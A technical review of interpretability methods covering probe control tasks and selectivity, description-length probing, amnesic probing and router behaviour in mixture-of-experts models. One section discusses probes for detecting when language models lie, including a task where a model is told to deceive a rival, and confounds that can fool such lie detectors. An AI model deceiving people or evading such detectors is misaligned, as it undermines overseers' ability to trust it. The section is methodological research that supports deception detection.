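This inference is reasonable but indirect. Selectivity rose by 5.4 points between the layers while real accuracy fell, so the direct evidence from the control is that words are harder to recognise from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang also describe the reversal as consistent across all probes and both tasks, but in their own results the bilinear dependency probe has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

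### Tie the random label to the shortcut

Probes can exploit a token's position in the text as well as word identity, including in the reasoning that current language models often write before they answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built controls for this case. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 tasks step by step and saved the activations at every token of the reasoning. Then they gave the model the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and replaced the last activation of that prompt with a saved one. They labelled the saved activation "recovering" if the model now answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. They trained a linear probe for each task to predict this label from the activation.

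They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The averages were 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by estimating how far along the reasoning an activation was. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe:

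- The *origin control* gives each position one random label and uses it for every question, with the overall share of recovering labels unchanged. It is Hewitt and Liang's design with positions in the place of words, and a probe can learn it only by recognising positions.
- The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but which questions succeed there becomes random. A probe can learn only the success rates.

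On the origin control, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.615 for LLaMA and 0.599 for Qwen, so the activations do contain some information about position. The selectivities were 0.221 and 0.197. On the within-position control, the probes averaged 0.552 and 0.532, with selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263, so success rates by position account for little of the real probes' performance. These selectivities are differences in AUROC and can't be compared with ELMo's, which are in percentage points.

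Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but a positive value can mean little. In the weakest case, a task about causal judgements, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, barely above guessing, and still had a within-position selectivity of 0.042. Its selectivity against the origin control was −0.021.

A probe could also beat both controls by recognising easy questions, which may recover at most positions. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested every probe on questions it had not been trained on, which rules out success from memorising individual questions but not from learning what easy ones have in common. Shuffling the labels within each question would address this, because it keeps each question's success rate but scrambles which positions the labels belong to.

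Other researchers have tied the random label to whole sequences or to inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that track a changing state through a sequence, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Its control moves each sequence's full run of labels to another sequence, so the labels still change realistically over time. Control accuracy on the odd-or-even task stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997.

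In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used probes with 1,024 hidden units to search the activations of six models for answers to simple questions, such as the colour of an object. For the control probes, each object had one random label, which stayed the same across its eight phrasings. Nadaf tested the probes on new objects and counted a prediction as correct if the right word was in the probe's top ten. The colour probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, while their controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that has learned which words are colours can score highly by putting nearly all of them in its top ten.

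Nadaf was right to reject these six results, but then treats them as evidence that the activations contain no recoverable information about an object's colour. They don't support that conclusion, because even a probe that identified every object's colour correctly could hardly have outscored the control. The same method separated probes from controls well when there were more possible answers. For example, one Gemma model's probe scored 0.94 at naming the category a word belongs to, while its control scored 0.17.

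### Probes for truth and deception

A probe meant to detect lies is less likely to memorise its labels than to learn another meaningful property that happens to agree with them, and random labels test only for memorisation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that factual truth can be decoded from a model's early layers but does not separate from sentence polarity (whether a sentence affirms or denies something) until the middle layers. A truth probe on an early layer may therefore partly detect negation, and it could still beat a control with random labels by a wide margin.

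*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an extreme case, which it calls perfect aliasing. In its task, a model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations where the model is expected to be truthful. The true answer is then always the answer the task prescribes, so training on either label produces the same probe. In the deceptive conversations the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to one. If it scores 0.2 as a truth detector, it scores 0.8 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The 0.2 therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth when it lies. The remedy is to train on examples in which the two labels sometimes disagree.

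Many lie detectors are open to a similar confusion. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier linear probes for truth, lying and deception. One was trained on data from a model whose system prompt instructed it to be honest or deceptive, so the probe could have learned to recognise the instruction. Using a simple probe doesn't prevent this, because the instruction may be as easy to decode as the lie.

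When a probe may be relying on the wording, it helps to also train a classifier that sees only the text and not the model's activations. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on short character sequences and compares it with the probe. It also uses a shuffled-label control and a control that randomly compresses each activation to 64 numbers. If the text-only classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model has inferred anything.

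### Choose the control label and the probe

The control label should depend on whatever the probe could most easily memorise, and that thing has to appear in both the training and test data. Otherwise, the control task is just ordinary label shuffling. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled a three-way label describing the evidence given to a model, and average accuracy fell from between 0.69 and 0.91, depending on the model, to 0.332. This rules out a probe that scores well on arbitrary labels for new examples, but accuracy would have fallen about as much if the real probes had relied on a few telltale words.

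Some properties have no natural unit to label. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a word-type control for parts of speech in six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer for every language except Igbo. For the topic of a news article, which belongs to the whole text, they compared the probe with an untrained network instead. They did the same for named entities, because a name can span several words and they saw no obvious way to assign a random label to the span. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling each word separately.

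A word-type control can also be a poor match for a property that depends mostly on context. Wang and colleagues probed for a word's depth in the grammatical tree of its sentence and for its distance from the word it depends on. Selectivity was negative throughout the model's training, because a word's identity is much easier to read from an activation than its place in the tree. But selectivity rose steadily during training while control scores barely moved, so the real probes were improving. Negative selectivity here is weak evidence that the model lacks the property.

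A linear probe is the sensible default, or a bilinear one for pairs of words. Barez and colleagues recommend using the least expressive probe that works, reporting control results, and repeating the finding over several seeds and data splits. A hidden layer needs justification, such as a clear gain on the real task that remains after the layer is made as small as possible. Aduah and Meyer chose 50 units as a compromise. Tuning the probe for selectivity should use separate data from the final test.

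Selectivity has no agreed threshold. Nadaf required 0.05, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) called its probes highly selective because control accuracy was significantly lower than real accuracy on all five of its tasks. With enough test data, ELMo's probe with a selectivity of 4.5 would also meet that standard. Publishing both accuracies along with their difference is safer, because two very different probes can have the same selectivity, as with 97 minus 71 and 60 minus 34.

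## Add the tests that selectivity leaves out

Selectivity penalises a probe for its ability to memorise. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that this is a mistake and recommend using the most accurate probe available, however large.

### The case for the most accurate probe

They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T, such as a word's part of speech, and an activation R:

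I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the tag, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, a probe that has "learned the task" has only found information that was already in the activations.

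Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task itself. Fixing one random tag for each word removes the ambiguity that makes tagging hard, so the best solution is a lookup table. Learning a language also involves a lot of memorising, so they see no reason to prefer probes that memorise badly.

As they point out, their theory has the awkward consequence that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. Processing a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and BERT loses none because it almost certainly gives different sentences different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about language and nothing about BERT. The same reasoning applies to a BERT with random weights, so mutual information can't show what training contributed.

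The usual reply is that probing measures how easy the information is to extract. For example, an encrypted file contains the same information as the original, but it can't be read without the key. Pimentel and colleagues accept measuring ease of extraction as a reasonable aim, but add that nobody had yet defined it rigorously.

Their experiments show why a definition is needed. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. In theory, BERT can't contain less information than fastText. But when they estimated information about parts of speech in eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was higher in only five, by at most 8.8% of H(T). In the others, the tags were evidently harder for the probes to extract from BERT with the available data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that the error in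 such a comparison is small when both probes fit their data about equally well.

Fixed word vectors are a strong baseline for other properties too. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) predicted the coordinates of cities from their names. With a one-hidden-layer probe, Word2Vec's fixed vectors reduced the error by 66.6% relative to a control with shuffled targets, while the best contextual model reduced it by 58.5%.

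### A probe that two controls rank differently

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tried to do without a separate classifier. They appended the word in question to its sentence and trained a prefix, a series of 200 artificial token vectors, that steers a frozen GPT-2 towards outputting the right tag. They compared this with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on one with random weights. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

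| Probe | Trained, real tags | Trained, control | Selectivity | Random, real tags | Random, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Two-layer MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three probes. But on the random GPT-2, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.58%), which suggests that it is the least able to learn the task by itself.

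Li and colleagues resolve the contradiction by questioning the assumption that a control task's random labels have nothing to do with the activations. If that were true, control accuracy would depend only on the probe and would stay the same when the network changed, but it fell sharply for all three probes when the network was random. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and a probe can score well on the control task because the trained network makes words easy to recognise. The ELMo results fit this explanation, since the same linear probe had different control accuracies on different layers.

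The random network is also an imperfect test of this probe, because the prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, and random layers may give it nothing useful to steer. Li and colleagues suggest something similar and leave the question open. The 13.14% result shows that the prefix can't do the task without trained layers, but it may still learn a good deal when the layers are trained.

### Measure the effort in bits

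*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) presents a way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In its setup, a sender has the activations and their labels, and a receiver has only the activations. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the activations are well organised for the task, a simple rule predicts most labels, so the message is short.

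In their *online code*, sender and receiver agree beforehand on the probe's design, seed and training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat, until all S blocks have gone through:

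L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations), summed over i = 1 to S − 1,

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Suppose there are 16 words and four possible tags, and the blocks end at words 4, 8 and 16. The first block takes 4 × 2 = 8 bits for any probe. If the activations are well organised, the probe might give the right tag a probability of 0.5 in the second block and 0.9 in the third. These blocks take 4 × 1 = 4 bits and 8 × 0.152 ≈ 1.2 bits, bringing the total to about 13.2. A probe that has to memorise might still give the right tag a probability of 0.25 in the second block and reach 0.5 in the third. Each of these blocks takes 8 bits, bringing the total to 24. Sending all 16 tags without a probe would take 32 bits. The two probes could have the same accuracy after training on all 16 words, but the second has a longer code because it needed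 more examples to get there.

Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the word vectors below the first recurrent layer, the probe was more accurate on the control tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. The code was still shorter for the real tags (173 kilobits) than for the control tags (302 kilobits). Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, but the code was shorter for the real task in all ten.

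They also used a second code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and prunes units that add more to that length than they save. On ELMo's first layer, it reduced the hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control. Pruning therefore set the probe's size automatically, while Hewitt and Liang had to search for it by hand.

Description length penalises memorising but does not rule it out. On the real tags, ELMo's first layer has a shorter code than the second (96 kilobits against 115), and part of that advantage may come from words being easier to recognise there. The gap between the control and real codes is larger on the second layer (602 kilobits against 419), and selectivity is also higher there. A researcher ranking layers still has to decide which of these quantities the claim is about.

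### Vary the probe's data on a random encoder

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones while changing how much labelled data the probe received. On parts of speech, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Share of the probe's training data | Best trained network | Untrained network, first layer |
|---|---|---|
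| 100% | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 |

Training the network seems to add only three points when the probe is trained on all the data, but it adds twenty when the probe gets 1%. With that little data, the untrained network also does worse than a table of each word's most common tag (81.8%). Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. In support, they found that probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained networks than from any trained one.

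The first layer of the untrained networks scored 93.7% and the second 90.5%. Most of the trained networks also scored higher in the first layer. A researcher who looked only at the trained networks might conclude that training places part-of-speech information in the lower layer, when the architecture produces that order even without training.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison in bits, keeping ELMo's trained word vectors and making the layers above them random. For parts of speech, the code was 462 kilobits on the word vectors, 294 on the first random layer and 192 on the first trained layer, so random mixing of context accounts for 62% of the trained layer's reduction. For labelling phrases, such as noun and verb phrases, the figures in the same order were 1,149, 1,081 and 570, so random mixing accounts for only 12%. The evidence that ELMo's layers learned something is therefore much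 stronger for phrases than for parts of speech.

### Information the network doesn't need

Even if training made a property easier to decode, the network may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one encoder's activations 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. The probe's training and test sets had no target words in common, so it could not have memorised the tense of each test word.

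Most of this information came from the encoders' initial word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. The rest is harder to explain. In a simpler experiment, they trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings and inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance.

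### Remove the property and watch the output

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from its activations. The method trains a linear probe to predict the property, removes the directions the probe relied on by projection, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe beats guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations. If its predictions get worse, the model may have been using the deleted information.

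This test has two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion does damage. The second gives the model back the true labels for the deleted property and retrains the output layer, to check whether losing that property explains the damage.

In BERT's last layer, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing. Deleting this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after), so the output step doesn't rely on it. BERT may still use it elsewhere, since deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers did some harm when the words BERT had to predict were hidden. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while random deletion reduced it only to 56.5%.

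The second result partly reflects the deletion method, which removed 585 of the activation's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran the test and had to remove 765 directions. Word-prediction accuracy fell to 14.6% with targeted deletion and even lower, to 4.9%, with random deletion. They then tried a method that removes one direction per tag, the difference between that tag's average activation and the average of the others. Accuracy fell to 65.4%, against 93.9% for random deletion. Another method, LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about the property, gave 71.0%. These results suggest that BERT's output does depend on part-of-speech information, but that the original deletion method caused much of the drop in accuracy.

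These methods miss anything a linear probe can't find, and they also remove whatever correlates with what it can find. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) notes the general concern that an intervention may change the target property only partly or alter other properties.

An intervention can also fail because the probe picked a poor direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied linear probes for numerical properties. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

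w = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a component that hardly varies can get an enormous weight from a slight chance correlation.

They probed Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, then swapped the activation's value along the probe's direction between people. The probe trained without the penalty had the lower prediction error on its training data (0.07, against 0.25 with the penalty), but swapping along its direction left the error in the model's predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With the penalty, that error fell to 7.1, close to the 6.4 from a direction trained on the interventions themselves. The probe that fit its training data better was thus a worse guide to what the model uses, although they chose the penalty by its intervention results,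 which favours the probe trained with it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, similarly found that the SAE latents most aligned with a truth probe need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

### An algorithm that only the probes found

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, chose a task with a known algorithm. They trained small transformers to give the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, which is

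⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B.

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the answer is 15. The obvious method is to compute Bᴰ, divide N by it, round down and take the remainder. Three networks with different seeds averaged 99.83% on new combinations of N and B.

Linear probes seemed to find these steps in order. At the token for D, they decoded Bᴰ at layer 0 (R² = 1.00) and the quotient at layer 2 (0.96). At an output token, they decoded the answer at layer 9 (0.94). A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of at most 0.50. But probes on the untrained networks could also decode much of the quotient, and training closed at most about a third of the gap between their score and a perfect one.

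Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output tokens use from the D token. They ran one prompt, but replaced what attention carries from the D token to the output tokens with the corresponding content from a second prompt. If that content included the quotient, a second prompt with a different N or B should change the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the network gave the second prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The quotient was decodable at the D token, but the output tokens used only the digit position from it.

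A search for a small set of attention connections that could do the task gave a similar result. It kept about 20% of the candidates, with 93.4% accuracy, and N, B and D reached the output tokens by mostly separate routes and combined there. The three networks shared 17 of the 18 token-to-token connections found in any of them. The output tokens may still carry out the division in some form, but Darade and Thorat did not analyse this. Other sets of connections might also be sufficient.

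### An order for the tests

Tests that take little time or compute should come first, because a probe that fails them rarely justifies the more demanding ones. Each row below assumes that the finding has passed the tests in the rows above it.

| Test | What passing permits a researcher to claim |
|---|---|
| The probe beats chance, and a baseline that sees only the text or fixed word vectors, on held-out data | This kind of probe can decode the property from these activations, and the words alone don't explain its score |
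| It beats a control task tied to the likeliest shortcut | Memorising that shortcut doesn't account for the whole score |
| It beats the same probe on random networks, in code length or with several amounts of probe data | Training made the property easier to decode at this layer |
| Deleting the property harms the output more than deleting as many random directions, and restoring the labels repairs most of the harm | The output depends on linear information at this layer that is, or closely tracks, the property |
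| Swapping what one route carries changes the output as predicted when prompts differ in the property, and not when they differ in other ways | This route carries the property towards the output, on the prompts tested |

A network could still use a property that fails the deletion test, either at another layer or in a nonlinear form. If the swap fails along a direction taken from a probe, the researcher should try a regularised probe or a direction trained on interventions before concluding that the network doesn't use the property.

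## Learn from how routers misbehave inside mixture-of-experts models

Engineers have trained routers inside language models for years, and some of the failures they've seen also affect the routers that researchers add to SAEs. A table showing which expert ran on each text records facts about the studied model. But a label such as "the chemistry expert" also implies that the router picks that expert because the text is about chemistry, and the real reason may be the training loss or the geometry of the activations.

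### From scores to a weighted sum

For each token, a native router takes the activation x that enters the layer and works in three steps.

1. It computes a score for every expert. The router is a matrix with one row per expert, and expert i's score is the inner product zᵢ = rᵢ · x of its row with the activation.
2. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The others do not run.
3. It turns the scores into weights pᵢ with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The layer's output is Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

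Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and k is 2. The first two run, with weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. (Some models apply the softmax to all four scores before dropping any, which gives 0.61 and 0.22.) Adding 5 to every score would not change which experts run or their weights, so a direction that raises all scores equally has no effect on routing.

### Collapse and the load-balancing loss

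For each token, the language-modelling loss trains only the experts that run. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, derive that an unselected expert's router row gets no gradient from the token either. This creates a feedback loop. An expert that scores slightly higher at the start receives more tokens and gets better at them, so training raises its score for similar tokens, while the neglected experts stay as they were. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that without a countermeasure, routers usually end up using only a small subset of the experts. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, call it specialisation collapse when the model doesn't use certain experts at all.

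The usual countermeasure is the load-balancing loss:

L = N Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of a batch's assignments that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that a softmax over all N experts gives to expert i. Designers add this penalty to the main loss with a small weight, such as the 0.01 that Chaudhari and colleagues use. If the weight is too low, the penalty has little effect, and if it is too high, the penalty harms the model's predictions.

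For example, a layer might have four experts and run one per token. If expert 1 receives 70% of the tokens and the others 10% each, and their average probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the loss is 4 × (0.7 × 0.55 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.15) = 1.72, compared with 1 for perfectly even use. The shares fᵢ come from counting tokens and have no gradient, so the loss affects the router only through the probabilities Pᵢ. The loss rises by 2.8 per unit of P₁ but by only 0.4 per unit of each of the others, so training lowers expert 1's probability relative to theirs.

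This formula does not depend on what the tokens contain. A router that gives each expert one subject and a router that assigns tokens to experts in rotation can both reach a loss of 1. An even spread of tokens across experts is therefore evidence that the penalty worked, but little evidence that the experts specialise.

Some recent models replace the loss with a bias added to each expert's score. The bias rises when the expert is underused and falls when the expert is overused.

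### Duplicated experts

Experts in a balanced layer can still be redundant. Two experts may learn the same function if they receive similar mixtures of tokens, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out that this can happen even when they receive entirely different tokens. It measures specialisation by how much the loss rises when one expert is removed. Training on the same data 32 times instead of once multiplied this rise by 1.1 in models with 16 experts and by 2.3 in models with 128 smaller ones. But repetition also harmed predictions more in models with more experts, so a large rise in loss when an expert is removed doesn't guarantee that the experts divide the work usefully.

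A small rise in loss after removing an expert is also ambiguous, because the expert could have a duplicate or could contribute little. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed active experts from one layer at a time in OLMoE, an open model that uses eight experts per token. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats on average, which corresponds to a rise of about 9% in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). In the last layer, removing seven raised the loss by 0.431 nats. They attribute the difference to redundancy in the earlier layers. However, removing a single expert also moved the residual stream 41 times as far in the last layer as in the first, so the early experts may just add little.

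### Similar activations get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that specialisation comes from the way a model arranges its activations, and not from the router. Their starting point is that the router is a linear map. If P is the router's matrix, h and h′ are two activations, and Π is a projection that keeps only the directions in which activations vary most, then

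‖Ph − Ph′‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(h − h′)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(h − h′)‖.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores. The first term on the right is the distance between the activations along the main directions, multiplied by how strongly the router can respond to those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is usually small. Tokens with similar activations must therefore get similar scores.

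In five models, tokens with similar activations had similar scores, but tokens with different activations sometimes had similar scores too. The pattern also held for whole texts. A passage from a web corpus and one from a mathematics corpus had less similar activations than two passages from the same corpus, and they used less similar experts. So a "mathematics expert" can emerge because mathematical text occupies its own region of activation space.

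The inequality holds for any matrix P, including a random one, so this pattern doesn't require the router to have learned anything. It also doesn't imply that activations sharing experts are similar. The paper's abstract calls similarity of activations "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert usage, but its plots show dissimilar activations sharing experts. Similar scores don't guarantee the same experts either, because a small change can swap two experts that are nearly tied. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1,200 main directions out of 2,048, the top expert usually stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens.

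### What balancing hides from the router

Their second result concerns the load-balancing loss. They model each activation as h = μ + ξ, where all tokens share μ, and ξ varies between tokens and averages to zero. If μ favours one expert, it does so for every token, and that expert gets too many. Wang and colleagues simplify the loss to the squared distance between the router's average probabilities and perfectly even ones. For small scores the softmax is nearly linear, so the ξ terms cancel in the average and leave approximately

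‖Pμ − mean(Pμ)‖² / E²,

where E is the number of experts. This is close to zero only if μ adds about the same amount to every score, in which case it has no effect on routing. The proof assumes a router trained for balance alone, so they expect real routers to weaken the shared direction without eliminating it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with the loss, fits this prediction. Its activations become more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs do not, and the router responds less to the main shared direction. Wang and colleagues saw no such suppression in Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were trained without the loss. But the developers of those models also used a different optimiser, Muon, and Trinity Mini's activations don't become more alike with depth, so its router has less to suppress.

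For a closer comparison, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and one with biases. At three layers, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. Their explanation is that Pᵢ depends on every expert's score, so each token changes every row, including those of experts that didn't run, and the rows acquire a common component. The run with the loss also had a penalty on large scores, which affects every row by the same mechanism, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

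A direction does not affect routing when every router row has the same component along it, whether that component is large or small. These findings are therefore compatible, although one describes a router that responds weakly to a shared direction and the other describes rows with a large component in common. In either case, a property that nearly all tokens in a batch share may be missing from the routing table even though the model represents it.

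### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

Ahrac and colleagues also explain why an expert tends to respond strongly to the tokens it receives. When token x goes to expert i, training changes both the router's row for that expert and the expert's input weights by multiples of x, so both are shaped by the same tokens. In three large models, selected experts responded more strongly when their router scores were higher.

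They then removed the router row's direction from the selected experts' inputs while keeping the routing fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median rise from removing control directions taken from the same experts' weights. The experts therefore use the information the router selects on. But an expert's strong response to chemistry tokens does not independently confirm that it is a chemistry expert, because the same tokens shaped both the router row and the expert.

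To see how much of a router's job is clustering, they built a router with no trained weights. Each expert keeps a running average of the activations it has received, and a token goes to the experts whose averages it resembles most, with biases to balance the load. Training perplexity was only slightly higher than with a learned router that also used biases (15.40 versus 15.01). The clustering router also balanced the load best. Its busiest expert had 3.7% more than the average load, compared with 8.4% for that learned router and 52.6% for one trained with the balancing loss.

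### The 60% overlap

Wang and colleagues also tested whether expert usage follows the content of a text. They took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition mathematics questions and ran them all through each of three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that covered 80% of the routing. They then measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of experts in both by the number in at least one.

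Routing overlapped by about 60% between different models' solutions to the same question, and by roughly the same amount between one model's solutions to different questions. It overlapped far more between two attempts by one model at the same question. Which model wrote a solution therefore affected the routing about as much as the question did.

This doesn't show that the question has no effect. That would require comparing these figures with the overlap between different models on different questions, but each comparison changed only the model or only the question. There is also no chance level to compare the 60% with. Two random sets that each contain three quarters of the experts overlap by 60% on average, and in a well-balanced model it takes a large share of the experts to cover 80% of the routing. All the texts were mathematics, so the result also doesn't rule out experts that specialise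 in mathematics as a whole.

Routing can also change once a model starts generating text, which a routing table built from prompts alone would not show. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, the model routed a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon to nearly the same experts while reading them, but the patterns diverged as it generated an answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10% but did substantial harm on generated text.

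### Evidence that experts have specific roles

*RouterInterp* finds that routing follows describable patterns, but these seldom match a single subject. For each expert, it takes the 20 SAE latents that best predict the expert's selection and assigns each latent's description to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one subject would occupy one cluster, and random assignment would spread the 20 latents over about 16.6. Experts averaged 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

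The gap between 11 and 16.6 suggests some coherence within experts, but the random figure holds only for clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, so shuffling the real latents among experts would give a better baseline. The written explanations provide stronger evidence. Another language model used them to predict when an expert would run, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Lists of frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting that the expert runs scored 0.26.

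*RouterInterp* suggests that balancing may cause some of the mixing. If a batch covers only a few subjects, the balancing loss pushes the router to spread each subject over all the experts. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, probably from thousands of documents, so the argument is more plausible for models that enforce balance on smaller portions of a batch.

Experts can also have real effects when the routing is arbitrary. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, trained small models with five routing designs and three seeds each. All 15 runs ended with perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72. Routers with frozen random directions did slightly worse, at 35.03, as did one that assigned tokens by a fixed rule, at 36.04. A standard linear router did better, at 32.76, mostly because it had more parameters. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that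 a model needed its particular division of tokens among experts.

They also compared experts across two seeds by listing the 20 words each expert promotes most. Each expert's list overlapped with its best match in the other model by 0.13 to 0.15 on average, which they describe as about 500 times the random level of 0.0003. But that baseline is for one random pair of lists, while they picked the best match among 1,024 experts. The best of 1,024 random lists from their vocabulary of 32,000 would have an overlap of about 0.03, so the measured overlap is about five times chance.

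In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Ternovtsii and Bilak labelled individual experts by the words each one promotes, then intervened on them. Pushing the routing towards an expert labelled "temporal" raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. Blocking that expert lowered it by 33.7%, and blocking a "geographic" expert lowered the probability of place words by 23.2%. Two other labelled experts had almost no effect, probably because the test prompts rarely activated them.

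Blocking random experts changed nothing, but this is a weak control. At most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run at a time, so a random expert would almost never have run on the prompt. A fairer control would block another expert that ran with a similar weight. These experts are also unusually simple, since each reads one direction and writes one direction, and the models have fewer than 85 million parameters.

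### Keep the preceding experts fixed

The wrong control can even reverse a conclusion. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (July 2026), Tian, Xu and Li asked whether the lower-scoring experts selected for a token add anything to the higher-scoring ones. For each expert, they found 128 directions that summarise the activations it receives. They then went through a token's selected experts from highest to lowest score and measured what share of the still-unexplained activation each one could account for.

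Tian and colleagues first compared each real route with *matched routes*, alternative sets of experts with similar loads. In all 39 combinations of model, layer and rank, the later expert added less than its counterpart in the matched routes. This doesn't establish that the router chooses its later experts badly, because the comparison also changes the preceding experts. When the researchers kept the real preceding experts and replaced only the later one, the selected expert did better than its replacement in all 39 cases.

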